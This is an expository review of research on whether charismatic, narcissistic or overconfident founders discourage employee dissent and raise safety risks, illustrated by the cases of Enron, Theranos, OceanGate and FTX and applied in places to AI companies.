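*When inspiration does not fit the bill* (Wegge, Jungbauer and Shemla, 2019) examined how people who like to direct themselves respond to charisma. Its 88 participants took part in a brainstorming competition. In the crisis condition, one group member made a show of walking out. Half the participants then had a charismatic leader, and half had one who left them alone. Charismatic leadership helped overall in the crisis, but it lowered the performance of people who scored high on self-direction.

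People high in self-direction are probably the ones a company would want examining a founder's claims, but the experiment measured how well they brainstormed, not whether they objected to anything. The subgroups were also small. If the researchers divided the 88 people evenly between crisis and control and between the two kinds of leader, each combination had 22 people, and only some of them were high in self-direction. The comparison with a hands-off leader also doesn't show whether self-directed people would have done better under an active leader without charisma.

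### Disloyalty and departure

Bosses often treat criticism as disloyalty, whether or not they are charismatic. In a field study and two experiments, Burris (2012) compared employees who challenged existing practice with those who spoke up in support of it. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas, partly because they saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening. Charisma could strengthen this reaction by making it harder to separate the leader from the cause, but Burris did not test that.

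The best-known account of a company that combined charisma with punishment concerns Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In *Charismatic leadership and corporate cultism at Enron*, Tourish and Vatcha consider how far the company resembled a cult. They describe two charismatic leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, who promoted an all-embracing vision. In their account, recruitment was rather like religious conversion, and the company rewarded conformity and penalized dissent. This fits the theory's claims about identification with a mission and the punishment of doubt.

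Tourish and Vatcha's study of Enron relies heavily on accounts that former employees published after the collapse, when they had good reason to remember their leaders as manipulative. They also chose Enron because it failed. A study of successful companies might find many with equally grand visions and intense recruitment. And Enron ranked employees against each other and pushed out those at the bottom, so staff had a financial reason to keep quiet even if they didn't admire their leaders.

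Fear of a leader explains the timing of the best-known internal warning at Enron better than devotion to him does. In August 2001, a day after Skilling resigned as chief executive, a vice president named Sherron Watkins wrote to Lay about the company's accounting. She later told Congress that confronting Skilling would have been a "job terminating move". The timing suggests that his departure made it easier for her to speak, and most studies of charisma lack this kind of before-and-after evidence. But Watkins feared for her job, and employees can have that fear under a boss they don't find inspiring.

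Researchers know the least about whether doubters leave. Wegge and colleagues staged a walkout to create a crisis for the remaining members, so they did not test whether charismatic leadership causes people to leave. Departures would also distort the surveys. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees think it is unsafe to disagree, and 20 of those 30 quit. A survey of the remaining 80 would find that 10, or 12.5%, feel unsafe disagreeing, down from 30%. The company would appear more open even though the leader had not changed.

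### Inspiring bosses and more voice

The survey evidence mostly links inspiring leaders with employees speaking up more, not less. These surveys usually measure transformational leadership, which is broader than charisma. Transformational leaders offer an inspiring vision and set a personal example, but they also encourage people to question assumptions and give them individual attention. *Could transformational leadership predict employee voice behaviour?* (2022) pooled 44 correlations covering 14,473 people and found an average correlation of 0.48 between this kind of leadership and voice, or speaking up at work, with a plausible range of 0.39 to 0.57. At 0.48, roughly two in three employees whose bosses are more transformational than most would also speak up more than most.

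Part of this result comes from the definition, which includes encouraging people to question assumptions. Employees who rate their leader highly on this should also speak up more, because the leader is asking them to. The vision and personal example are closer to charisma. They might have no effect on how much employees speak up, or even reduce it, while the other behaviors raised the average.

James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) compared transformational leadership, in which managers inspire employees, with managerial openness, in which they listen to employees' ideas and take them seriously. In a study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain, they found that openness was more consistently related to suggestions for improvement, even after accounting for differences in employees' personality and job satisfaction. Openness seemed to work through psychological safety, meaning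 that employees with open managers thought speaking up was less risky. The manager's behavior mattered most for the best-performing employees.

Menges similarly advises charismatic leaders to step down from the podium after giving a speech and ask people what they think. A founder can be both charismatic and open, and the restaurant study suggests that openness does more than charisma to make people willing to disagree. The study also suggests that an employee's own manager could matter more than a founder the employee rarely meets.

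Suggesting an improvement takes less courage than objecting to a launch. Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which offers ideas for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which criticizes something harmful. Much of the research covers promotive voice or combines the two. For example, in *We need more voices, not less! Promoting employee voice through transformational leadership*, Bohle, van Beurden and colleagues (2025) surveyed 128 Chilean employees three times about promotive voice. Zhou and colleagues measured voice in general, but expected narcissistic leaders to suppress criticism more than suggestions, because criticism threatens the leader's self-image more. A founder could therefore inspire many product ideas but few safety objections, and a survey that combined the two would still show a high level of voice.

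### What the questionnaires measure

The most damaging objection to these surveys is that their questionnaires confuse what leaders do with the effects on followers. Partly for this reason, Daan van Knippenberg and Sim Sitkin (2013) argued that researchers on charismatic and transformational leadership should go "back to the drawing board". McGuire and colleagues make the same objection and add that the questionnaires also confuse leaders' behavior with their intentions and skill. An employee who calls a leader "inspiring" is describing their own reaction as well as the leader's behavior. Antonakis and colleagues proposed a signal-based definition of charisma that avoids this problem.

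Such a questionnaire can produce a correlation between charisma and speaking up even when the two are unrelated. Suppose eight employees rate their bosses' charisma and report how often they themselves speak up. Each score starts at zero. A boss who really uses charismatic tactics gets one point for charisma, and an employee who really speaks up gets one point for voice. But employees who like their boss rate everything about work generously, so they add a point to both scores.

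| Employee | Boss uses charismatic tactics | Employee speaks up | Employee likes boss | Charisma score | Voice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| E | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| F | Yes | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| G | No | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| H | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Four of the bosses use charismatic tactics, and two of their four employees speak up. The other four bosses don't, and two of their employees also speak up. The tactics make no difference, so the true correlation is zero. But the two questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.5, about the same as the meta-analysis found, entirely because liking raises both scores. If liking added only half a point to each score, the correlation would still be 0.2.

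The example doesn't prove that the real correlation is an illusion, but the 2022 meta-analysis found a stronger association when studies used self-reported data, as one would expect if generous answers were inflating it. Asking supervisors to rate how much employees speak up helps only partly, because a supervisor may notice more initiative in friendly employees. Causation can also run the other way, since an employee whose boss adopts a suggestion may well find that boss more inspiring afterwards.

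The same flaw can exaggerate the harm that leaders do. Employees who dislike a boss may call the boss a narcissist and also say that everyone is afraid to speak, whether or not their colleagues keep quiet. So if a survey asked an AI company's staff about both the founder and their freedom to disagree, their answers would be weak evidence of how openly people disagree there, whether those answers were favorable or unfavorable.

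Experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers decide what the leader does. Measuring charisma still takes some judgment. Engelbert's two coders agreed only weakly at first about which tactics appeared in each sentence, and settled their differences by discussion. The greater weakness is that an actor in a video has no power over the people watching. None of Engelbert's participants had spent years on the speaker's project, owned shares in it or risked losing a job by objecting.

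## Do charismatic leaders and founders take more risks with safety?

Companies with overconfident chief executives tend to have more workplace injuries, and companies with narcissistic ones tend to have more product-safety crises. Research on charismatic chief executives mostly concerns business strategy rather than safety. Founders seem to be more overconfident than hired chief executives, but the main study of founders and product recalls does not establish whether founders' companies make less safe products.

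People who describe a bold founder often fail to distinguish between charisma, narcissism, overconfidence (overrating one's own ability or one's company's prospects) and having started the company. A shy founder can be overconfident, and a charismatic chief executive can be cautious and hired from outside the company. Researchers also measure these traits in different ways, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

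### Charisma

In *Earthquake or glacier?*, Wowak, Mannor and colleagues (2016) studied 113 chief executives of large American companies in the S&P 500. They found broad support for their theory that charismatic chief executives change strategy more from year to year, depart further from industry norms, and put more emphasis on social responsibility. Some effects of charisma grew with a chief executive's time in office, while others faded.

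None of these outcomes measures safety. An AI company could depart from industry norms by skipping tests its rivals run or by holding back a model they would sell.

Charismatic chief executives also seem to influence companies they don't run. *Follow the leader (or not)*, a study of large American companies, found that firms were more likely to imitate a rival with a charismatic chief executive and less likely to imitate one with a narcissistic chief executive. Both effects were stronger in fast-changing industries. If AI companies behave the same way, comparing them could hide the effect of charisma on safety. For example, if a charismatic founder cut testing short and rivals followed, all of the companies would look equally careless.

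Outside experts may not correct for a leader's charisma, even when they have a professional reason to be skeptical. Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi (2009) analyzed the first letters that new chief executives wrote to shareholders. The sample included 367 changes of chief executive between 1990 and 1999, according to strategy+business. When a letter set out a charismatic vision, financial analysts gave the company more favorable recommendations and agreed with each other more, but their forecasts of its performance tended to be less accurate.

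### Narcissism

Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests, so in 2007 Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick looked for signs of narcissism in public documents. Their index measured how prominently the chief executive appeared in annual report photographs and press releases, and how much more the chief executive earned than other executives. To check the index, they asked securities analysts to rate 40 of the chief executives, and the ratings matched it closely (a correlation of 0.82).

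*Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) recounts findings that companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results. A researcher told Singapore Management University that acquisitions suit narcissists partly because the press covers the large ones. An extra month of safety testing doesn't attract that kind of attention.

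Narcissism also has a more direct link to safety. Among 395 listed American companies between 2006 and 2010, those with more narcissistic chief executives launched more new products, a larger share of which were radically new. They were also more likely to have product-harm crises, in which a product turns out to be defective or dangerous. This was partly because these companies competed more aggressively. The link with crises was weaker at companies with more powerful marketing departments, apparently because those departments made the company pay more attention to customers.

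More launches could account for some of the extra crises. If every new product has a 5% chance of causing a crisis, a company that launches 40 products should expect two crises, compared with one for a company that launches 20 and tests them equally well. The public still suffers the extra harm, but the remedy would be fewer launches as well as better testing.

The evidence on innovation is also mixed. The University of Groningen's *Do narcissistic CEOs really foster radical innovation?* reports that narcissistic chief executives favored refining what their companies already did over exploring new fields, perhaps because exploration takes years to pay off.

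Narcissists may also weaken the people who are supposed to restrain them. PsyPost's *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* describes a study of board meeting transcripts from 88 American companies, covering 197 chief executives between 1994 and 2015. The researchers started with more than 1,900 companies and kept those with enough data, so the sample may not be typical. They were particularly interested in chief executives who also chaired the board, and so controlled the meetings meant to oversee them.

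### Overconfidence

The best evidence that a leader's character can harm people comes from research on overconfidence. *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions and where employee turnover was higher, and weaker where unions were strong and corporate governance was effective. Heavier workloads and a poor safety culture seemed to explain the injuries.

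These conditions matter for AI companies because founder-led startups usually concentrate decisions at the top and have no union. But the study cannot rule out another explanation, that boards choose overconfident leaders when they want fast growth and the growth itself overloads the staff.

Overconfident leaders may also mislead people outside the company. Their firms are about 25% more likely to face securities class actions, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In these lawsuits, shareholders typically accuse a company of misstating or hiding something important. One of the researchers, Mark Humphery-Jenner, suggested that high-tech companies may be especially likely to have overconfident chief executives because they may want leaders who are willing to take risks.

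Overconfidence, however, does not produce the same behavior as charisma. Kowalzick's *Hubristic CEOs Avoid Change in Firms’ Overarching Trajectories*, which used data on about 1,200 chief executives, found that those with exaggerated self-confidence changed their companies' strategy and top management less. They may see little reason to question a course they have chosen. At an AI company, such a leader might take bold technical risks while refusing to revise a release policy that has begun to fail.

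### Founders

Founders seem to be more confident than the professionals who succeed them. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups at large American companies and found that founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors. The researchers also examined earnings forecasts and when chief executives cashed in their stock options, since someone who keeps options long after they become valuable probably expects the share price to keep rising.

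*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risks and attributed this to overconfidence. But these were business risks rather than safety risks. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that founder-led companies in the United States spent more on research and equipment. Such spending risks investors' money, but it can also pay for safer products.

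The closest evidence on injuries is about chief executives' power. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) used 31,924 yearly records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses when the chief executive had a strong formal position or a lot of expertise, but more when the chief executive's power came from owning shares.

Founders often have all three kinds of power, so the net effect is unclear. A strong chief executive might also discourage employees from reporting injuries, which would make the workplace look safer than it is. But there were also fewer days away from work, and a company can't hide an absence as easily as an injury.

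### Stock options and product recalls

A stock option lets a chief executive buy shares later at a price fixed today. If the share price rises, the option can become very valuable, but if it falls, the chief executive doesn't have to use it. Chief executives with options therefore gain more from success than they lose from failure, which can make risks attractive.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether paying chief executives in stock options makes products more dangerous. They tracked 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2011. The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, and the researchers counted recalls in the FDA's two most serious classes, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. Companies that paid a larger share of the chief executive's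 compensation in options over two years were more likely to have a recall the following year.

The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives. Adam Wowak said founders were "more or less immune" to it, and thought they might care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*).

The result is easy to misread as evidence that founders have fewer recalls. It shows only that their recalls depend less on options. A simplified version of the statistical model makes the difference clear:

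*R* = *a* + *bO* + *cF* + *dOF*

Here *R* is the chance of a recall, *O* is the share of pay in options, and *F* is 1 for a founder and 0 for anyone else. The effect of options is *b* for hired chief executives and *b* + *d* for founders, so options don't change a founder's chance of a recall if *d* = −*b*. But the difference in the chance of a recall between a founder and a hired chief executive with the same pay is *c* + *dO*, which also depends on *c*. The table shows two invented groups of founders, and options have no effect on the chance of a recall in either.

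| Chief executives | Chance of a recall with few options | Chance of a recall with many options |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 10% | 20% |
| Founders, if careful | 6% | 6% |
| Founders, if careless | 25% | 25% |

The careless founders have the most recalls, although stock options have no effect on these founders. The NC State ERM Initiative lists the study's three hypotheses, none of which concerned whether founders had more or fewer recalls overall.

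Founders' existing wealth, rather than devotion to the company, could also explain why options don't influence them. Another five million dollars in options will matter little to a founder who already owns a billion dollars' worth of shares. That founder may still have a strong financial reason to hurry, and pay is a rival explanation for haste at AI companies too. But shares, unlike options, lose value when a gamble fails.

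### Seeking gains and avoiding losses

Recalls seem to depend more clearly on whether a leader focuses on achieving gains or avoiding losses, which psychologists call a promotion focus and a prevention focus. In *The Role of Personality in Product Recalls*, Gass (2023) compared 136 healthcare companies between 2005 and 2017. Companies had more medical device recalls when their chief executives focused on gains, and fewer when they focused on avoiding losses. A focus on avoiding losses also tended to mean fewer new devices.

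Gass's result fits the evidence on injuries. *Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) found more injuries under gain-seeking chief executives and fewer under loss-avoiding ones. Employees' workload partly explained the difference. Claims Journal (2026) describes a related study of more than 500 chief executives of large American companies. Those who had lived through the most damaging natural disasters between the ages of 5 and 15 ran companies with about 24% fewer workplace injuries. The executives had these experiences long before they led companies, so the companies' safety records cannot have caused the experiences.

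The two kinds of focus are independent, so a person can be high in both. A founder can be eager to cure cancer and also worried about catastrophe, as several AI founders appear to be. Chief executives also pass their focus on to employees, according to earlier research that Gass cites. Loss-avoiding chief executives had the strongest effect on recalls when they were also chief operating officers, directly in charge of daily work.

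Gass also studied how quickly companies act once they know about a defect, which is similar to vulnerability response at an AI company. Across 1,573 recalls under 110 chief executives, companies issued recalls sooner when their leaders were more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry and more reactive to threats. The effect was stronger when the press had recently covered the chief executive negatively, which suggests that these leaders acted partly out of fear of public disapproval. A founder who receives flattering coverage might feel less of that pressure.

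### Inspiration and clear instructions

Most research on leadership and safety studies supervisors at factories, hospitals and construction sites rather than chief executives. It usually measures transformational leadership. Employees who like their boss may rate both the boss's leadership and workplace safety generously.

On average, inspiring leaders help with safety. *Safety leadership*, a meta-analysis by Clarke (2012), found that both transformational (inspiring) leadership and transactional leadership, which sets clear tasks, goals and expectations, played a role in getting employees to follow safety rules and take part in safety work.

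In *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety*, Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues (2022) compared kinds of leadership across a larger sample, 175 articles covering 104,364 employees. They sorted leadership into five kinds and safety into seven measures, including injuries, rule-following and employees' knowledge of safety. Task-oriented leadership (planning work and setting clear expectations) contributed most to safety overall, followed by leadership that builds good relationships. Change-oriented leadership, which includes the transformational kind, did not come first on any of the seven measures.

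Task-oriented leaders had the largest effect on safety climate, motivation, rule-following and voluntary participation, according to Haskayne School of Business' *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022). Transformational leaders had a sizeable effect only on climate and participation. The researchers suspect that employees sometimes find a message about change more ambiguous than an instruction to check a valve. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning journals may have favored studies with positive results.

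A newer meta-analysis of 102 studies produced a different ranking. *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that transformational leadership accounted for the largest share of the explained differences in safety behavior, at 21.4%. Authentic leadership accounted for 21.3% and transactional leadership for 8.6%. The simple correlations were much closer together, at 0.24 for transformational and 0.19 for transactional leadership. A correlation of 0.24 means that transformational leadership can account for only about 6% of the differences in safety behavior between employees.

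Li and colleagues included only employees' reports of their own behavior, not accident or injury records. They also divided leadership into narrower styles, with no broad category for task-oriented leadership. The study by Lyubykh and colleagues is therefore the better guide to how inspiration compares with clear instructions, but the newer study by Li and colleagues is a reason not to treat the ranking as settled.

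The two studies agree more about high-risk workplaces. Lyubykh and colleagues found that task-oriented leadership worked especially well there. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between transformational leadership and safety behavior was somewhat weaker in high-risk workplaces (0.22) than in low-risk ones (0.28).

Harsh leaders may get obedience without initiative. In two samples totaling 794 employees, Li and colleagues found that people under abusive leaders followed safety rules more but volunteered less for safety work. That is a bad tradeoff for a company whose worst dangers aren't covered by rules yet, because it needs people to look for problems without being asked.

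Employees' beliefs about management's priorities also seem to matter. A meta-analysis by Beus (2016), *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that perceived management commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of safety climate. OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries* describes a Canadian survey of 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers at 54 organizations. The chief executive's effect on injuries was largely indirect and depended on supervisors and workers. An inspiring speech about safety could easily have little effect on an engineer whose own manager rewards only speed.

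### From injuries to AI models

Injuries and recalls differ from AI accidents in who gets hurt. Li and colleagues classified information technology as low-risk work because people in offices rarely have accidents. By that standard, training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is low-risk work. Miners have a personal interest in reporting a weak roof, but an AI model may endanger people outside the company, who cannot see the problem and have no supervisor to report it to.

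Injuries are also common enough to count, so safety researchers can learn from thousands of minor ones. But a company may be good at fixing minor faults and still be unprepared for a rare catastrophe. If one AI company has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 2% chance, the first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has about an 82% chance. If both went ten years without a disaster, outsiders would therefore learn very little about which company was safer.

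Recalls are a closer comparison because they concern products that hurt customers. But the FDA sets the rules and can order a company to withdraw a dangerous medical device, so a chief executive has limited freedom to ignore a serious defect. AI companies have more discretion over what counts as a defect. They can repair a model on their own servers within hours, which makes releasing it early less dangerous than releasing a pacemaker early. But they cannot get back copies that people have downloaded.

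Data breaches would be a still closer comparison, but researchers have barely studied how chief executives' personalities affect them. In *Corporate Governance and the Insider Threat*, Plachkinova and Gala (2024) note that researchers have paid little attention to top executives' influence during breaches. They planned to measure how twelve breaches at the phone company T-Mobile affected its competitors' share prices, which would not show whether a different leader would have prevented a breach or disclosed it sooner. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Case for Lean Cybersecurity Leadership* discusses overconfidence among 34 executives responsible for cyber risk, but this small group provides little evidence about chief executives.

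The findings on workload, attention and control over decisions are the most likely to apply to AI companies. Tired engineers miss faults in software as well as in factories, and a leader who thinks mainly about gains can neglect a failed safety test as easily as a faulty device. Outsiders can also look for evidence of all three in a company's records. The effect of a founder's personality is harder to isolate because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they also differ in funding, staff and strategy.

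## What went wrong at Theranos, OceanGate and FTX?

Theranos sold unreliable blood tests, OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible that later imploded, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX let a sister company spend its customers' money. At all three, insiders noticed serious problems and told someone in charge. None managed to stop the founder from within, and several resigned or lost their jobs.

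The three cases show how leaders can use a founder's story to dismiss warnings. But they can't establish that charismatic founders cause more disasters than other founders, because these companies are famous for failing.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at age 19. She promised that a small machine would run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, so doctors could catch diseases early. In a 2014 talk she recalled an uncle who had died of cancer and described a world in which nobody would have to "say goodbye too soon".

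Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined in 2013, soon after university, because they admired this goal. Both saw the company's Edison machine fail quality-control checks, which test whether a machine gives the right results for samples with known values. *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, describes a trial of the machine on 66 blood samples from people with syphilis. It detected 65% of them on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company's validation report claimed 95%. At 65%, 23 of the 66 people would have wrongly tested negative.

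Shultz wrote to Holmes about such problems in 2014. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, replied by belittling Shultz's knowledge of laboratory science and demanding an apology. Shultz quit, and so did Cheung, who had raised her own concerns with Balwani. Theranos's lawyers later threatened both of them, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the Theranos board and believed Holmes over his grandson. This is probably the best evidence of charisma's influence at the company. The elder Shultz had little reason to fear Holmes, and he had no training to judge a blood test. Antonakis and colleagues expect people who lack such expertise to rely on a leader's signals. Employees had more ordinary reasons to keep quiet, including strict confidentiality agreements and the threat of a lawsuit. Carreyrou reports that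 Holmes told staff she was building a religion and that anyone who didn't believe in it should leave, which could silence even people she hadn't persuaded.

Adam Rosendorff, a former Theranos laboratory director, testified at Holmes's trial that he had asked her to delay the September 2013 launch in Walgreens pharmacies because the tests weren't ready, but the company went ahead. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2018 complaint, Theranos's own machine never ran more than about 12 of the over 200 tests the company offered, and other manufacturers' equipment ran most of the rest. Holmes and Balwani, who raised over $700 million, told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, but the company earned little more than $100,000 that year.

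Outsiders finally stopped Theranos, with help from employees it had driven out. Cheung and Shultz talked to Carreyrou. In September 2015, about 17 months after leaving the company, Cheung also took her objection to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and this time it led to action. The agency's inspectors found that Theranos had reported the results of a clotting test for 81 patients despite erratic quality checks. Doctors use the test to set doses of a blood thinner, and a wrong dose can cause a stroke or dangerous bleeding. In January 2016 the agency declared "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", and it later revoked the laboratory's certificate. Theranos voided two years of Edison results.

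### OceanGate

Stockton Rush cofounded OceanGate in 2009 and became its chief executive in 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* in 2025. According to the report, one of the founders described the plan as a fleet of four or five deep-diving submersibles that customers could charter anywhere in the world. Rush reportedly saw the company as the "SpaceX for the ocean". He was selling adventure and innovation, so a founder can evidently override people who worry about safety without promising to save humanity.

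Rush chose carbon fiber for the hull of the submersible *Titan* because it was lighter than steel or titanium. No recognized standard existed for carbon-fiber submersible hulls. OceanGate planned to have an independent classification society check the design, witness the important tests and inspect the vessel, but abandoned the plan in 2018 because Rush thought it would take too long.

In January of that year David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separating layers and small holes) in the first hull. Rush called a meeting. According to the transcript quoted in the BBC's *Boss of Titan sub firm said*, he told Lochridge that "No-one is dying under my watch" and called the venture one of the safest things he would ever do. According to the US Coast Guard's 2025 findings on the same meeting, reproduced in Aerossurance's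 *OceanGate Titan*, Rush acknowledged that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but said his views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". Rush also said he wouldn't force people to join his "religion". OceanGate dismissed Lochridge within four days.

Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OceanGate sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and he dropped the complaint. Neither the OSHA investigator nor the responsible Coast Guard officer could later recall any contact between the two agencies about the company. Lochridge told GeekWire that the agencies had let him and others down.

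The submersible industry objected too. In March 2018 a committee of the Marine Technology Society (2018) drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern". The committee accused OceanGate of misleading the public by advertising that *Titan* would meet or exceed a classification society's safety standards when the company apparently didn't intend to follow that society's rules, and asked for a testing program with an independent witness. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter, but one signatory told the NTSB that Rush had received it and had called classification "too expensive". OceanGate later described *Titan* as experimental on its website, possibly in response to the criticism, but it didn't bring in an independent witness.

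Karl Stanley, who built and operated his own uncertified submersibles, gave a more personal warning. He dived in *Titan* in April 2019, heard cracking, and wrote to Rush the next day that part of the hull was breaking down. The two then argued for six weeks about how to tell whether the sub was safe (Stanley and Rush, 2019, *Extracted Emails Mr. Stanley in exchanges with Mr. Rush, OceanGate*). Stanley wanted about 50 dives to full depth before OceanGate took paying customers. Rush answered that a fixed number of dives could hide damage that built up with use, and that acoustic sensors for detecting cracks were a better guide. He asked Stanley to keep his opinions to himself and wrote that he would "shut down the company, before I will operate an unsafe sub".

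Rush was partly right to treat safe dives as evidence that the hull was sound. If a hull has the same chance *p* of failing on every dive, its chance of surviving 50 dives is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. This drops below 5% only when *p* is above about 6%, so even 50 safe dives can't rule out a hull that fails on one dive in 20. If damage accumulates, past dives are an even worse guide to the next one.

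Stanley was right about the hull. In June 2019, an employee found a crack in it. The director of engineering told Rush the hull was "done" and refused to approve the summer's expedition, and OceanGate dismissed him shortly afterwards. But the company also canceled the expedition, had the hull tested, condemned it and built another. Rush therefore largely kept his promise to Stanley, at considerable cost.

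OceanGate had little evidence that its second hull was safe. It first tested two one-third-scale models, and neither withstood pressure equivalent to the *Titanic*'s depth of about 3,800 meters. One imploded at the equivalent of 2,800 meters, and staff stopped the other test at 2,500 meters because the model was about to fail. The company then changed its manufacturing method and built a full-size hull, which survived a pressure-chamber test equivalent to 4,200 meters. A submersible's safety factor is the depth at which it fails divided by the greatest depth at which it may operate. OceanGate originally aimed for 2.25, but the chamber test established only that the factor was at least 4,200 ÷ 3,840, or about 1.1. The 11 test dives before the first *Titanic* expedition went no deeper than 170 meters.

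On July 15, 2022, as *Titan* was returning from a dive to the wreck, the people inside heard a loud bang. Passengers and staff were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

The sensors had recorded the damage. Some measured strain, or how much the hull deforms under pressure. OceanGate's staff plotted strain and depth side by side against time, which made a change hard to see. NTSB investigators used a standard method and plotted strain directly against depth. Up to and including the dive with the bang, the plot was a straight line, so doubling the pressure doubled the strain. On later dives, the line bent in shallow water. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had separated. Near the surface they deformed separately, but deeper down the water squeezed them together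 until they behaved like an intact hull again.

Rush had told Stanley that OceanGate would never dive without this monitoring system. The system gave the warning Rush had said it would, but nobody at OceanGate understood it.

A contractor passed on passengers' concerns about the bang and raised her own about navigation. One of OceanGate's directors told her, "You have a bad attitude, you don't have an explorer mindset," and added that many people couldn't handle working with innovative cowboys. The company sent her home before her contract ended. The director's reply is the clearest example in the three cases of someone using a company's story to reject a specific warning. It came from someone other than Rush, which suggests that others had learned to use his way of talking.

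*Titan* made three more dives that month. OceanGate then left it outdoors for part of a Canadian winter and towed it through open ocean the following spring. No employee, director or regulator had stopped the dives by June 18, 2023, when *Titan* imploded at a depth of 3,363 meters, killing all five people aboard, including Rush.

Investigators heard contradictory accounts of OceanGate's culture. Employees on the last expedition told the NTSB that safety was a priority, and the operations manager said it was something Stockton Rush "preached a lot". They considered the small boats used to ferry people the biggest hazard. Former employees said the company ignored problems with the submersible's design. Both accounts may be true, since a company can take care with its boats while neglecting the design of its submersible. Several of the strongest critics had also left by 2023, so the remaining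 staff were likely to describe the company more favorably. One witness at the Coast Guard's hearings, who had kept his clashes with Rush private, said that most people "would eventually just back down to Stockton" (American Press' *'All good here' was 1 of the final texts sent*).

The two official investigations give different weight to culture. The Coast Guard listed a toxic workplace, in which firings deterred people from raising concerns, among eight primary causes. The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites poor engineering, misread data and weak rules, but does not mention culture. Money also mattered. By 2023 OceanGate was asking employees to postpone their salaries, while some passengers had paid years in advance. Rush had formal power as well as charisma, as chief executive, chief pilot, main investor and, in practice, safety officer of a company of about 30 people.

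### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. This strategy, "earning to give", comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund committed about $160 million to causes including pandemic prevention and AI safety.

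The first objections came early. In April 2018 about half of Alameda's staff walked out. Tara Mac Aulay, a cofounder who left with them, later wrote that concerns about risk management and business ethics were part of the reason. According to a 2023 report by FTX's bankruptcy managers, an FTX lawyer who questioned Alameda's lack of controls lost their job less than three months after being hired. When the president of FTX's American exchange complained about how Bankman-Fried ran the company, FTX cut the president's bonus, and a company lawyer told him to apologize. He refused and later resigned.

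The fault that ruined FTX was deliberate. An exchange normally sells a trader's holdings automatically when the trader's losses grow too large. FTX secretly exempted Alameda from this rule in its software, so Alameda could borrow from FTX's customers effectively without limit. When Alameda's lenders demanded repayment in mid-2022, Alameda paid them with customers' deposits, according to its chief executive, Caroline Ellison. Bankman-Fried's companies went on buying property in the Bahamas, sponsoring sports and making grants and political donations.

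John Ray, who had also overseen the liquidation of Enron, took over FTX in November 2022. In his first court declaration he wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Employees asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. Robert Cleary, the bankruptcy court's independent examiner, reported in 2024 that FTX had paid more than $25 million to settle with whistleblowers, which suggests that devotion to the mission had not kept everyone quiet.

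Competitors and customers brought down FTX. The news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's shaky finances on November 2, 2022, and the head of the rival exchange Binance announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, about $8 billion of which was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

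### Did the promise to do good discourage scrutiny?

The promise probably made some people trust Bankman-Fried more, but the evidence is weaker than his reputation suggests.

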